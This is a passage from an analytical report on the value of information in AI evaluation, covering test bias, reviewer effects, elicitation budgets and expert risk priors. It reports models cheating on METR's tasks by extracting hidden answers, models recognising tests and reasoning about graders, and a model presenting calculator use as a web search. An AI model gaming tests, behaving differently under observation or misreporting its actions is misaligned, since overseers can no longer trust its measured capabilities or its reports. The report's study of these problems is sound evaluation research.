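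*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) comes closer to the full method, with a framework for companies choosing which uses of AI to try out. The analyst calculates EVPI as a ceiling on the value of any pilot, then the EVSI of a specific pilot with a stated number of cases in each arm and a three-year horizon. Under the framework, a company should not run a pilot that costs more than its EVSI unless it has another stated reason to do so. A "shadow run", in which the company records the system's errors but not its effect on the business, has an EVSI of zero for judging business value, though the company may still want one to learn about risks.

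The framework leaves those risks mostly outside the calculation. Instead, it assigns each use a risk tier from a table, which its designers describe as prototype policy, and allows vetoes. That may be reasonable for a company pilot, but disputes over a frontier AI release are usually mainly about the chance and size of serious harm. No developer appears to have published a full VOI calculation for such a release.

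### A deployed agent and its reviewers

The closest thing to a costed evaluation programme comes from Zara, a deployed AI agent that interviews job candidates by video. It belongs to micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study 2,611 real interviews that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026). The firm could benefit from a finding that human evaluation is worth its cost, though the working paper does not claim this.

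The reviewers scored 14 batches of interviews, about one every two weeks, on a checklist that covered delays, interruptions, sound quality and similar problems. On the same batches, one of the two main reviewers scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other. The stricter reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, so the raw average stayed flat even as the agent improved. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

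This adjustment was possible because one reviewer had scored every batch. Without that overlap, micro1 could not have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent, however many interviews it scored. An EVSI calculation that treated reviewers as interchangeable would have overestimated the value of a larger batch.

The single index also hid a temporary rise in critical failures, which usually meant that sound and picture were badly out of sync. The share of interviews with a critical failure rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. If the firm would decide whether to withdraw an update based on critical failures, relying on the index could have led it to the wrong decision in the spring.

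### Why evaluation needs repairs

Zhang and Esposito also model what evaluation is worth to a firm. In their model, evaluation has no value unless the firm's repairs depend on the results. For the same reason, EVPI is zero for a committee that would choose the same drug whatever it learned. The principle applies equally to an AI developer that has already committed to a release date and a set of safeguards.

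In one example, a firm faces two possible faults. Exactly one is real, with equal probability for each. The real fault costs the firm 10 units, and a repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Gain if evaluation identifies the fault | Value of evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Evaluation is most valuable when the firm can make only one repair, because it has to choose which fault to fix. If the firm can repair both, evaluation only saves it the cost of an unnecessary repair. So a firm can't set its evaluation budget sensibly without knowing how many engineers are available to act on the findings.

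There is little evidence that micro1 made its repairs in response to evaluation. Findings arrived about every two weeks, but the firm updated the live agent only three times in five months, and no entry in its change log cites an evaluation finding. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within a week of reviewers completing a batch, compared with 67% expected by chance. Engineers may still have used the findings, because the same test detected the connection only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change came up to three weeks after a finding.

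### How often to evaluate

An agent can change between evaluations even when nobody intends it to. The supplier of the underlying model may update it, someone may alter a setting without recording it, or different kinds of people may start using the agent. An evaluation therefore becomes weaker evidence of the agent's current reliability as it ages.

Zhang and Esposito turn this into a formula for how often to evaluate, using three quantities:

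- **c** is the cost of evaluating one batch.
- **q** is the rate of drift: the variance that unrecorded changes add each week to the firm's estimate of reliability.
- **κ** is the cost of being uncertain: the expected weekly loss for each unit of that variance. It is larger when the agent handles more work, when each failure costs more, and when the failure rate responds more unevenly to changes in reliability.

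Let P be the variance just after an evaluation. After s weeks it has grown to P + qs. If the firm evaluates every h weeks, the average variance over the interval is P + qh/2, and the average weekly cost is:

c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. If each batch is large enough that P hardly depends on h, the cost is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where −c/h² + κq/2 = 0. Solving for h gives:

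h* = √(2c/κq)

The best interval grows with the square root of a batch's cost, so quadrupling the cost only doubles the interval. The formula assumes that the loss grows with the square of the firm's error and that engineers can make whatever repair the estimate indicates. The second assumption doesn't fit micro1 very well, because it had three updates in five months.

Zhang and Esposito estimated q but did not calculate h*, because they observed neither c, the cost of a batch, nor κ. They report that the firm paid its raters $7,806 a month, or roughly $3,600 per batch. This only approximates c, because the raters also scored interviews from test versions of the agent. κ is much harder to estimate, because the firm would need to know what a failure costs and how failures vary with reliability.

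We can still work backwards from the firm's two-week evaluation interval. With q estimated at about 0.0074 squared standard deviations a week, that interval is optimal if κ is about $240,000. At that κ, misjudging the agent's reliability by 0.2 standard deviations would cost micro1 about $9,700 a week, or between 11 and 30 cents per interview at the volumes it handled. Its managers may be able to judge whether that is plausible. If the loss were a quarter as large, evaluating every four weeks would be optimal.

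Zhang and Esposito calculate how long an evaluation stays useful, instead of calculating h*. They treat it as useful until the standard deviation of the firm's estimate reaches 0.20, the size of the largest change they saw around an update. This would take about five weeks, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. The interval is wide because 14 batches provide little information about the rate of drift.

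The five-week figure does not include costs, so it is not a recommended interval between evaluations. It also depends on the choice of 0.20. A firm that cared about changes half that size would reach the limit after about one week.

Most of the unexplained movement in the agent's reliability was a single jump in late May, not the steady drift the formula assumes. After allowing for that jump, Zhang and Esposito could not detect any further drift between updates. Evidence about an agent like this could stay accurate for months and then suddenly become wrong, so a firm might do better to run small, frequent checks for jumps and a full evaluation when one appears. A frontier model's evaluation can also go out of date because a newer model replaces the one tested.

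### What the programme would have to achieve

Zhang and Esposito can't say how much the evaluation programme improved the agent because the firm evaluated it throughout, so there is no control group. They instead calculate a break-even point based on support tickets in which candidates complained about interviews.

The firm received about 1,400 interview tickets in September. It would have received about 1,800 if their ratio to technical-issue tickets had stayed the same as in May. The difference before rounding is 428 tickets. At $100 per complaint, that reduction saves $42,800 a month, so the programme covers its $7,806 in rater pay if it caused about 18% of the reduction.

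This leaves out the time engineers spent acting on the findings, which is a serious omission because evaluation has value only through repairs. The last column below adds a hypothetical $10,000 a month for that time.

| Cost of one complaint | Credit needed to cover rater pay | Credit needed with $10,000 of engineering time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | 73% | More than 100% |
| $50 | 36% | 83% |
| $100 | 18% | 42% |

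The figure of 428 is also on the high side. The number of interview complaints stayed roughly flat between May and September, while technical tickets and the number of interviews grew. If technical tickets grew for unrelated reasons, the comparison would exaggerate the improvement. September was also a favourable month to choose, because the average reduction from June to September was much smaller. If the reduction were half of 428, the programme would need credit for 36% at $100 per complaint, even without counting engineering time.

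On the other hand, fewer complaints are only one possible benefit. A better interviewer might also help the firm choose better candidates, and some people who have a bad interview never complain.

The break-even calculation covers the whole programme, so the firm can't use it to decide whether to pay for another batch or make each batch larger. For that, the firm would need to know how often a finding leads to a repair and how much a typical repair helps. Zhang and Esposito recommend recording which finding prompted each code change and deliberately varying the amount of evaluation over time. Evaluating only some groups of users would not provide a control group, because everyone uses the same agent and a repair reaches them all at once.

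## Experiments on AI evaluations: what a test result says about risk

To calculate EVSI, an analyst needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each test result if the real risk is high and if it is low. The success rates in the regulator example were hypothetical, but for a real AI evaluation somebody has to estimate them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test in which a model receives 520 harmful requests and refuses them all. Suppose an unsafe model would give a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and an acceptable one once in 2,000. The unsafe model would then pass 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time. A developer who thought the two cases equally likely before the test would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44% after it passed. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 refusals in a row would be enough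 to raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of ten.

A test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply needs far fewer trials. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 refusals at the one-in-1,000 rate. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against both models, a failed attempt gives no information about whether the model is safe.

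These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the rates in the test match the rates in use. If the rates don't match, more trials won't remove the resulting error.

### How bias limits the value of more runs

Systematic error, or bias, is the difference between the test result and the truth that would remain after unlimited runs. An evaluator can subtract whatever part of the bias is known, but the unknown part still distorts the result.

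Let τ² be the variance of that unknown part. If it is independent of the truth, the standard deviation of the updated mean in the EVSI formula becomes:

s = σ²/√(σ² + τ² + v)

More runs reduce the sampling variance v, but not τ². If τ equals σ, then s is at most σ/√2, so with a prior centred on the break-even point, even unlimited runs are worth only about 71% of EVPI. This percentage is lower if the prior already favours one option, because a test with a large unknown bias can rarely justify switching to the other.

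| Size of τ | Ceiling on EVSI, prior centred on break-even | Ceiling on EVSI, prior mean one σ from break-even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% of EVPI | 100% of EVPI |
| σ/2 | 89% | 71% |
| σ | 71% | 30% |
| 2σ | 45% | 2% |

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model would succeed at a harmful task more than 20% of the time in real use. The developer's prior for this success rate has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A wrong choice costs $1 million for every point between the true rate and 20%, so EVPI is $3.99 million. The developer can run a simple test with a τ of 10 points or a more realistic one with a τ of 5 points. For either test, v is about 1,600/n squared points after n runs.

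| Runs | EVSI of the simple test | EVSI of the realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | $2.46m | $2.90m |
| 100 | $2.71m | $3.36m |
| 400 | $2.79m | $3.51m |
| Unlimited | $2.82m | $3.57m |

Twenty-five runs of the realistic test are worth more than any number of runs of the simple one. Going from 100 to 400 runs of the simple test adds about $79,000 in value. Replacing those 400 runs with 100 runs of the realistic test adds about $567,000, so the developer should be willing to pay up to that much extra for it. A developer who ignored bias would value the 300 additional simple runs at $208,000, more than two and a half times what they are worth.

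A second simple test would also help if its bias were unrelated to the first one's. Averaging the two would raise the ceiling from $2.82 million to $3.26 million. If both tests were wrong for the same reason, the second would add almost nothing.

### Errors in scoring

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

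| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, which counts stolen answers as failures, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. Counting them as successes multiplies the estimate by about 24 or more. More runs would narrow the interval but would not help METR choose between the rules, and the right rule may depend on the decision. A stolen answer is poor evidence that a model can do an engineer's job, but it could be quite good evidence that the model can find weaknesses in a computer system.

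METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models, citing other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Similarly, when a test has a large τ, the formula keeps the updated estimate close to the evaluator's prior estimate.

Faulty tasks are another source of bias. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

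Some tasks reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass, so it is hard to tell whether the faults raise or lower scores overall. The highest pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. That leaves 144 failures, so at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks must have been passed. The pass rate on the other 531 tasks could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, depending on how many of the broken tasks were passed. Chance alone, with 731 tasks, would give a margin of only about 3 percentage points either way.

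Even when a task is sound, passing it may not reflect a model's skill. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Budget, tools and prompts

An evaluator also has to decide how much help to give the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions research showing that better prompts, more tools or several attempts can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A test that leaves these out tends to understate what a determined user could achieve.

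In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write while it works. They gave each of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five attempts at every task with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and five without it.

| Test | Upper end of usual budget | Budget in the experiment | Average gain in score |
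| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, so an evaluator can't just add 12 points to every score from the smaller budget. This variation contributes to τ. FrontierMath's average comes from only 12 tasks.

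A generous budget can cause the opposite error. McFadyen and colleagues let a model make hundreds of submissions and gave it credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. Someone using a model to attempt a crime may be unable to recognise the right answer among several wrong ones.

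In hacking, a user can often check whether an attack has worked, so large budgets are more realistic. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, and newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. A correction based on last year's models would therefore probably be too small for this year's.

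There may be no token budget at which the evaluator can safely stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Long attempts also leave less money for repeat attempts. Twenty attempts at 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one at 50 million, if each uses its full allowance. The short attempts reduce v, while the long one reduces the bias. AISI acknowledged that its own work on cyber tasks had enough runs to show that budget matters but too few to estimate true success rates precisely.

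In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The models completed 5,907 runs of general office-style tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. One scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

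Starace wrongly predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. An evaluator also could not pick one best scaffold for all questions, because the simplest gave Opus its best results on the easier questions and its worst on the harder ones.

### Models that recognise tests

A further problem with testing how a model tends to behave is that the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence in September 2025 that models can recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took GPT-5.2 transcripts from several kinds of test and from real use, and asked a separate copy of the model whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of the real ChatGPT conversations.

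Many of the tests were easy to spot because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file with a telltale name. A model could also recognise a mathematics test and still do its best, so recognition alone doesn't bias a result. The results for tests of misbehaviour are more worrying, because in 62% to 76% of those transcripts the model's written reasoning discussed how somebody might be checking or grading it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues don't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, so their figures can't give a value for τ.

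They do suggest that the biases of different tests could be related. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, evaluators who combine many tests can learn only what that strategy reveals. In the safeguards example, the second simple test would then be nearly worthless.

### Predictions checked after release

The most direct way to estimate τ is to predict what a model will do after release and then compare the prediction with what it does. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had a model that was not yet released write a new one. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, such as lying to the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader counted these misbehaviours in real conversations with the model.

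Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall.

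A developer already knows the previous model's rates, so the simulation is valuable only if it improves on them. It improved on them in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer most needs a warning about these categories but doesn't know in advance which they will be.

The largest error was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If this is right, improving the simulation would have helped much more than adding conversations.

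They also repeated the predictions using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside evaluator without access to the developer's data should therefore expect a larger τ, and could use figures like these to estimate the value of access.

Like any random sample, the simulated conversations will probably miss very rare failures. Because the same grader marks both the predictions and the outcomes, the comparison can't reveal the grader's mistakes. The comparison counts misbehaviour whether or not it hurts anyone.

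### Surrogate outcomes in medicine and AI

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate outcomes such as laboratory measurements, but they can estimate its size if earlier trials recorded both the measurement and survival. For each trial, they plot the treatment's effect on survival against its effect on the measurement, then fit a line. Some of the scatter around the line comes from chance within each trial. The rest gives an estimate of τ, because it reflects how wrong a prediction for a new drug could be even if the drug's effect on the measurement were known exactly. The estimate applies only to similar drugs and patients, a limit noted in NICE's guidance on surrogates.

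To do the same for AI, researchers would need released models, each with a test score and a measure of the harm it caused. They would have little data, because there are few releases and serious harm is rare. Developers also add the strongest safeguards to the models with the most worrying scores. If the safeguards work, those models might cause the least harm, and the scores would appear useless or misleading. A medical trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, but nobody could reasonably assign safeguards at random to models that might help with a mass killing.

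Evidence linking AI evaluation scores to actual harm is hard to find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this link among the field's unsolved problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict models' real-world behavior, and mentions error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones.

Researchers have worked on parts of the link between test results and risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adjusts failure rates for how often each kind of harmful request comes up in real conversations, because a 1% failure rate matters more for a common request than for a rare one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) goes further by using a model of uplift to connect safeguard test results to risk, but describes it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

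A more practical first step might be to link quick tests to slower ones, since an evaluator can run both on the same model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. The first is automated tests that take a few days, and the third can include trials with human participants and take several weeks. AISI called it a key open question how far results from one tier can stand in for those from a higher one. With first- and third-tier results for a dozen models, AISI could estimate the τ of the quick tests as a medical researcher does. The estimate would not include any bias in the slower tests.

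### Whether experts can supply τ

When data are missing, health economists ask experts for a probability distribution. For an AI evaluation, the experts would have to judge how wrong the test might be, and a recent case suggests this is difficult. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older test that had become unreliable. After its audit in July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, even though the specialists behind it had just examined the same kinds of fault in the older test.

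Experts may also decline to give numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning deceiving its overseers in pursuit of its own goals. Two reviewers tried to express the strength of the evidence as likelihood ratios. They found that the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles. But the reviewers left the numbers out of their main text because the judgements were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Most of the disagreement was about τ, meaning what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to real use.

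In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write that formal methods of combining expert opinion can take months. They add that the quantities being estimated usually can't be observed. That makes it hard to tell which experts estimate them well.

A developer may not need an exact figure, though. In the safeguards example, suppose 100 runs of the realistic test cost $300,000 more than 400 runs of the simple one. The realistic test is worth the extra money if its τ is below about 7 points, and experts who couldn't agree on an exact number might still agree that it is below 7. They would also have to judge the simple test's τ, which the example puts at 10 points. If it were 5 points, the same as the realistic test's, the 400 simple runs would be worth more than the 100 realistic ones, and the developer should keep the simple test.

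## Risk models, expert judgement and cost records: the remaining inputs

Besides a likelihood, an EVSI calculation needs a prior, the loss from a wrong decision, how long the decision will matter, and the chance that anyone will act on the result. ENBS also needs the cost of the test. Health economists have routine sources for most of these inputs, but the sources for AI are newer and less extensive.

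### A prior on harm

Health economists can usually build a prior from earlier trials, but a prior for harm from AI has to come almost entirely from experts. SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method in which a route to harm is divided into steps and experts estimate how much an AI system with a given test score would change each step.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on a single step, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems tries to build and install working malware there. They gave the experts a starting figure of a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success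 if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models available in early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

These ranges reflect a disagreement about what Cybench measures, which running it more times would not resolve. The experts worked in two groups, and for the second exercise the final estimates were between 35% and 45% in one group and either 27% or 28% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is too messy for isolated puzzles to reveal much about it.

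The panel was also very small. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. They excluded two of the seven because of misunderstandings, so the estimates for the harder exercises come from five people.

A larger study by the same organisation covers whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, for attacks that range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four factors:

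expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers used historical data to estimate each risk factor in the absence of AI, then asked security experts how each would change as an AI model solved harder tests. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. For one risk model, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this format to reduce overconfidence. With two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between, the process can take weeks or months.

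The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between distance and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so their stated confidence was not equally reliable. Murray and colleagues gave every expert equal weight. Lorenz and Fritz note that established methods can instead weight experts by performance. These methods require questions with known answers that resemble the questions being estimated.

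For the other eight risk models, a language model played five invented experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Its ranges also tended to be narrower, which can lower the expected loss even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this average:

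average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of attacks is 10, the average is about 24 when the plausible range is 5 to 100, but 10 when the range is 5 to 15. This effect of the upper limit on the average helps to explain the odd result that the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

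The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel on biological risk for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached several specified abilities. An EVSI calculation needs the average rather than the median, because expected loss depends on the average. In a panel of 46, one expert who answered 50% would raise the average by about a percentage point and barely move the median. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a simpler model for converting test results into estimates of this kind of risk, and combines expert opinion with historical cases.

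An overconfident prior usually makes EVSI too low, but an error in the estimated chance of harm can make it too high or too low. In the earlier regulator example, with €50 million of harm at stake and stronger safeguards costing €8 million, perfect information is worth €4.2 million at a 10% chance of harm, €6.7 million at 16%, the break-even point, and €4.0 million at 50%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 50% would therefore pay almost the same to learn the truth, though they would disagree about which safeguards to use in the meantime.

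### What a loss is worth

NICE can price a QALY, but AI developers and regulators have no agreed equivalent. The nearest candidate is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. According to the Stanford economist Charles Jones, US government agencies use values of about $10 million or more. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he uses that figure to estimate how much a country should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

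NICE's threshold implies a much lower figure than the value of a statistical life. At £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, forty years of full health are worth £1 million to £1.4 million before discounting. The figures differ partly because NICE's threshold reflects what a fixed budget could buy elsewhere, while the value of a statistical life reflects how much of their own income people would give up to reduce their risk of death.

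The estimated loss depends a good deal on how deaths are valued. The median expert's increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk of an epidemic amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Valuing each death at $10 million gives a loss of $12 billion, while valuing each QALY at £35,000, with 40 healthy years lost per death, gives about £1.7 billion.

Some dangerous industries limit risk instead of putting a price on harm. Murray and colleagues note that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment, and they hope similar estimates will help AI regulators set limits on expected harm. But a limit still implies a price. If a regulator requires safeguards costing €8 million whenever the chance of a disaster exceeds one in 1,000, it is treating that disaster as a loss of at least €8 billion. A regulator that took its limit from another industry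 would also adopt that industry's judgement about which benefits justify the risk.

Jones asks what share of GDP a country should spend each year on reducing the chance that AI causes human extinction. Let s be that share. The best choice satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the remaining chance of extinction, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by one year of their consumption. The effectiveness of the spending is η, the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. For a rough estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, which is $10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three implies that the country should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP.

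His full model gives 15.8% at its baseline values, almost nine times as much. Most of the difference comes from η. The baseline assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. This implies an η of about 0.27 at the solution, and nobody has the data to choose between that value and 0.01.

Jones's calculation includes the value of reducing risk but not the value of learning how large the risk is, though it suggests that learning this could be valuable. With the other baseline values unchanged, his equations imply that the best amount to spend is zero if the risk without any spending is below about 0.24%. If that risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. A study that could tell these cases apart would therefore influence a very large budget.

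His baseline counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the far future. Counting future generations would raise the value assigned to the loss by an amount that is hard to estimate.

Putting a higher value on the loss does not always make a test more valuable. The table below shows the regulator example at different levels of harm, with the same realistic test and 10% prior chance of danger.

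| Harm from a dangerous model | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI of the realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €5m | Ordinary safeguards | €0 | €0 |
| €50m | Ordinary safeguards | €4.2m | €3.6m |
| €80m | Either | €7.2m | €6.5m |
| €500m | Stronger safeguards | €7.2m | €4.4m |
| €1bn | Stronger safeguards | €7.2m | €1.9m |
| €2bn | Stronger safeguards | €7.2m | €0 |

Above €80 million, the regulator would use stronger safeguards anyway, so information is valuable only because it might show that they are unnecessary. EVPI stops rising because it can't exceed the cost of unnecessary safeguards. EVSI falls because the test misses one dangerous model in 20, and each miss costs more. At €2 billion, even a reassuring result wouldn't justify ordinary safeguards, so the cheaper test has no value for this decision. A regulator in that position should look for a test that misses fewer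 dangerous models.

Most of the expected loss may also come from a very unlikely case. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of causing €1 million of harm, a 9.9% chance of causing €50 million and a 0.1% chance of causing €100 billion. The expected loss is €106 million, and the last case accounts for 94% of it. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, that case would appear about ten times, so the estimate would have a standard error of around 30%. An analyst can solve this by simulating the rare case separately and weighting it by its probability, but someone still has to choose that probability.

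The human estimates in the ransomware study have a milder version of this problem. The average simulated loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. An analyst who used a typical loss instead of the average would understate the danger, and would overvalue or undervalue the test depending on where the break-even point lies.

### How long the decision lasts

An AI model may matter for a much shorter time than the five or ten years that health economists often assume for a treatment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a capabilities index. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much longer than three months. After another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance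 lasted a year*.

Seven weeks is probably too short an estimate of service life, because people keep using a model after it loses the lead. The time a developer takes to replace its own model is another guide. In Epoch AI's list of release dates, OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 came about nine weeks apart on average. The gap was about the same for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

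Restrictions on a model can also lose their effect when someone else publishes a model with the same ability. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If that gap applies to a dangerous ability, a developer's decision to withhold it makes a difference for only four months. However, the gap is measured with an index of general ability, so it could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

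Suppose a test's results are worth $1 million for each week a developer can use them, and the model will be in service for 18 weeks. The test is worth $18 million if its results are ready on release day, but only $9 million if it starts that day and takes nine weeks. At a price of $12 million, it would be worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

An evaluation can regain its lost value if its results also apply to the next model. With a prior centred on the break-even point, EVSI is proportional to s, the standard deviation of the updated mean. If the old and new models' risks have a correlation of 0.5 and the priors are equally wide, s is half as large for the new model as for the old one. Another 18 weeks of service then add $9 million, which brings the total back to $18 million. A third model, whose risk has a correlation of 0.25 with the first model's, would add $4.5 million.

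There is some reason to expect results to carry over between successive models, because they may be quite similar in general ability. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2.4 points in nine weeks, while the uncertainty interval around GPT-5.4's score is about ten points wide.

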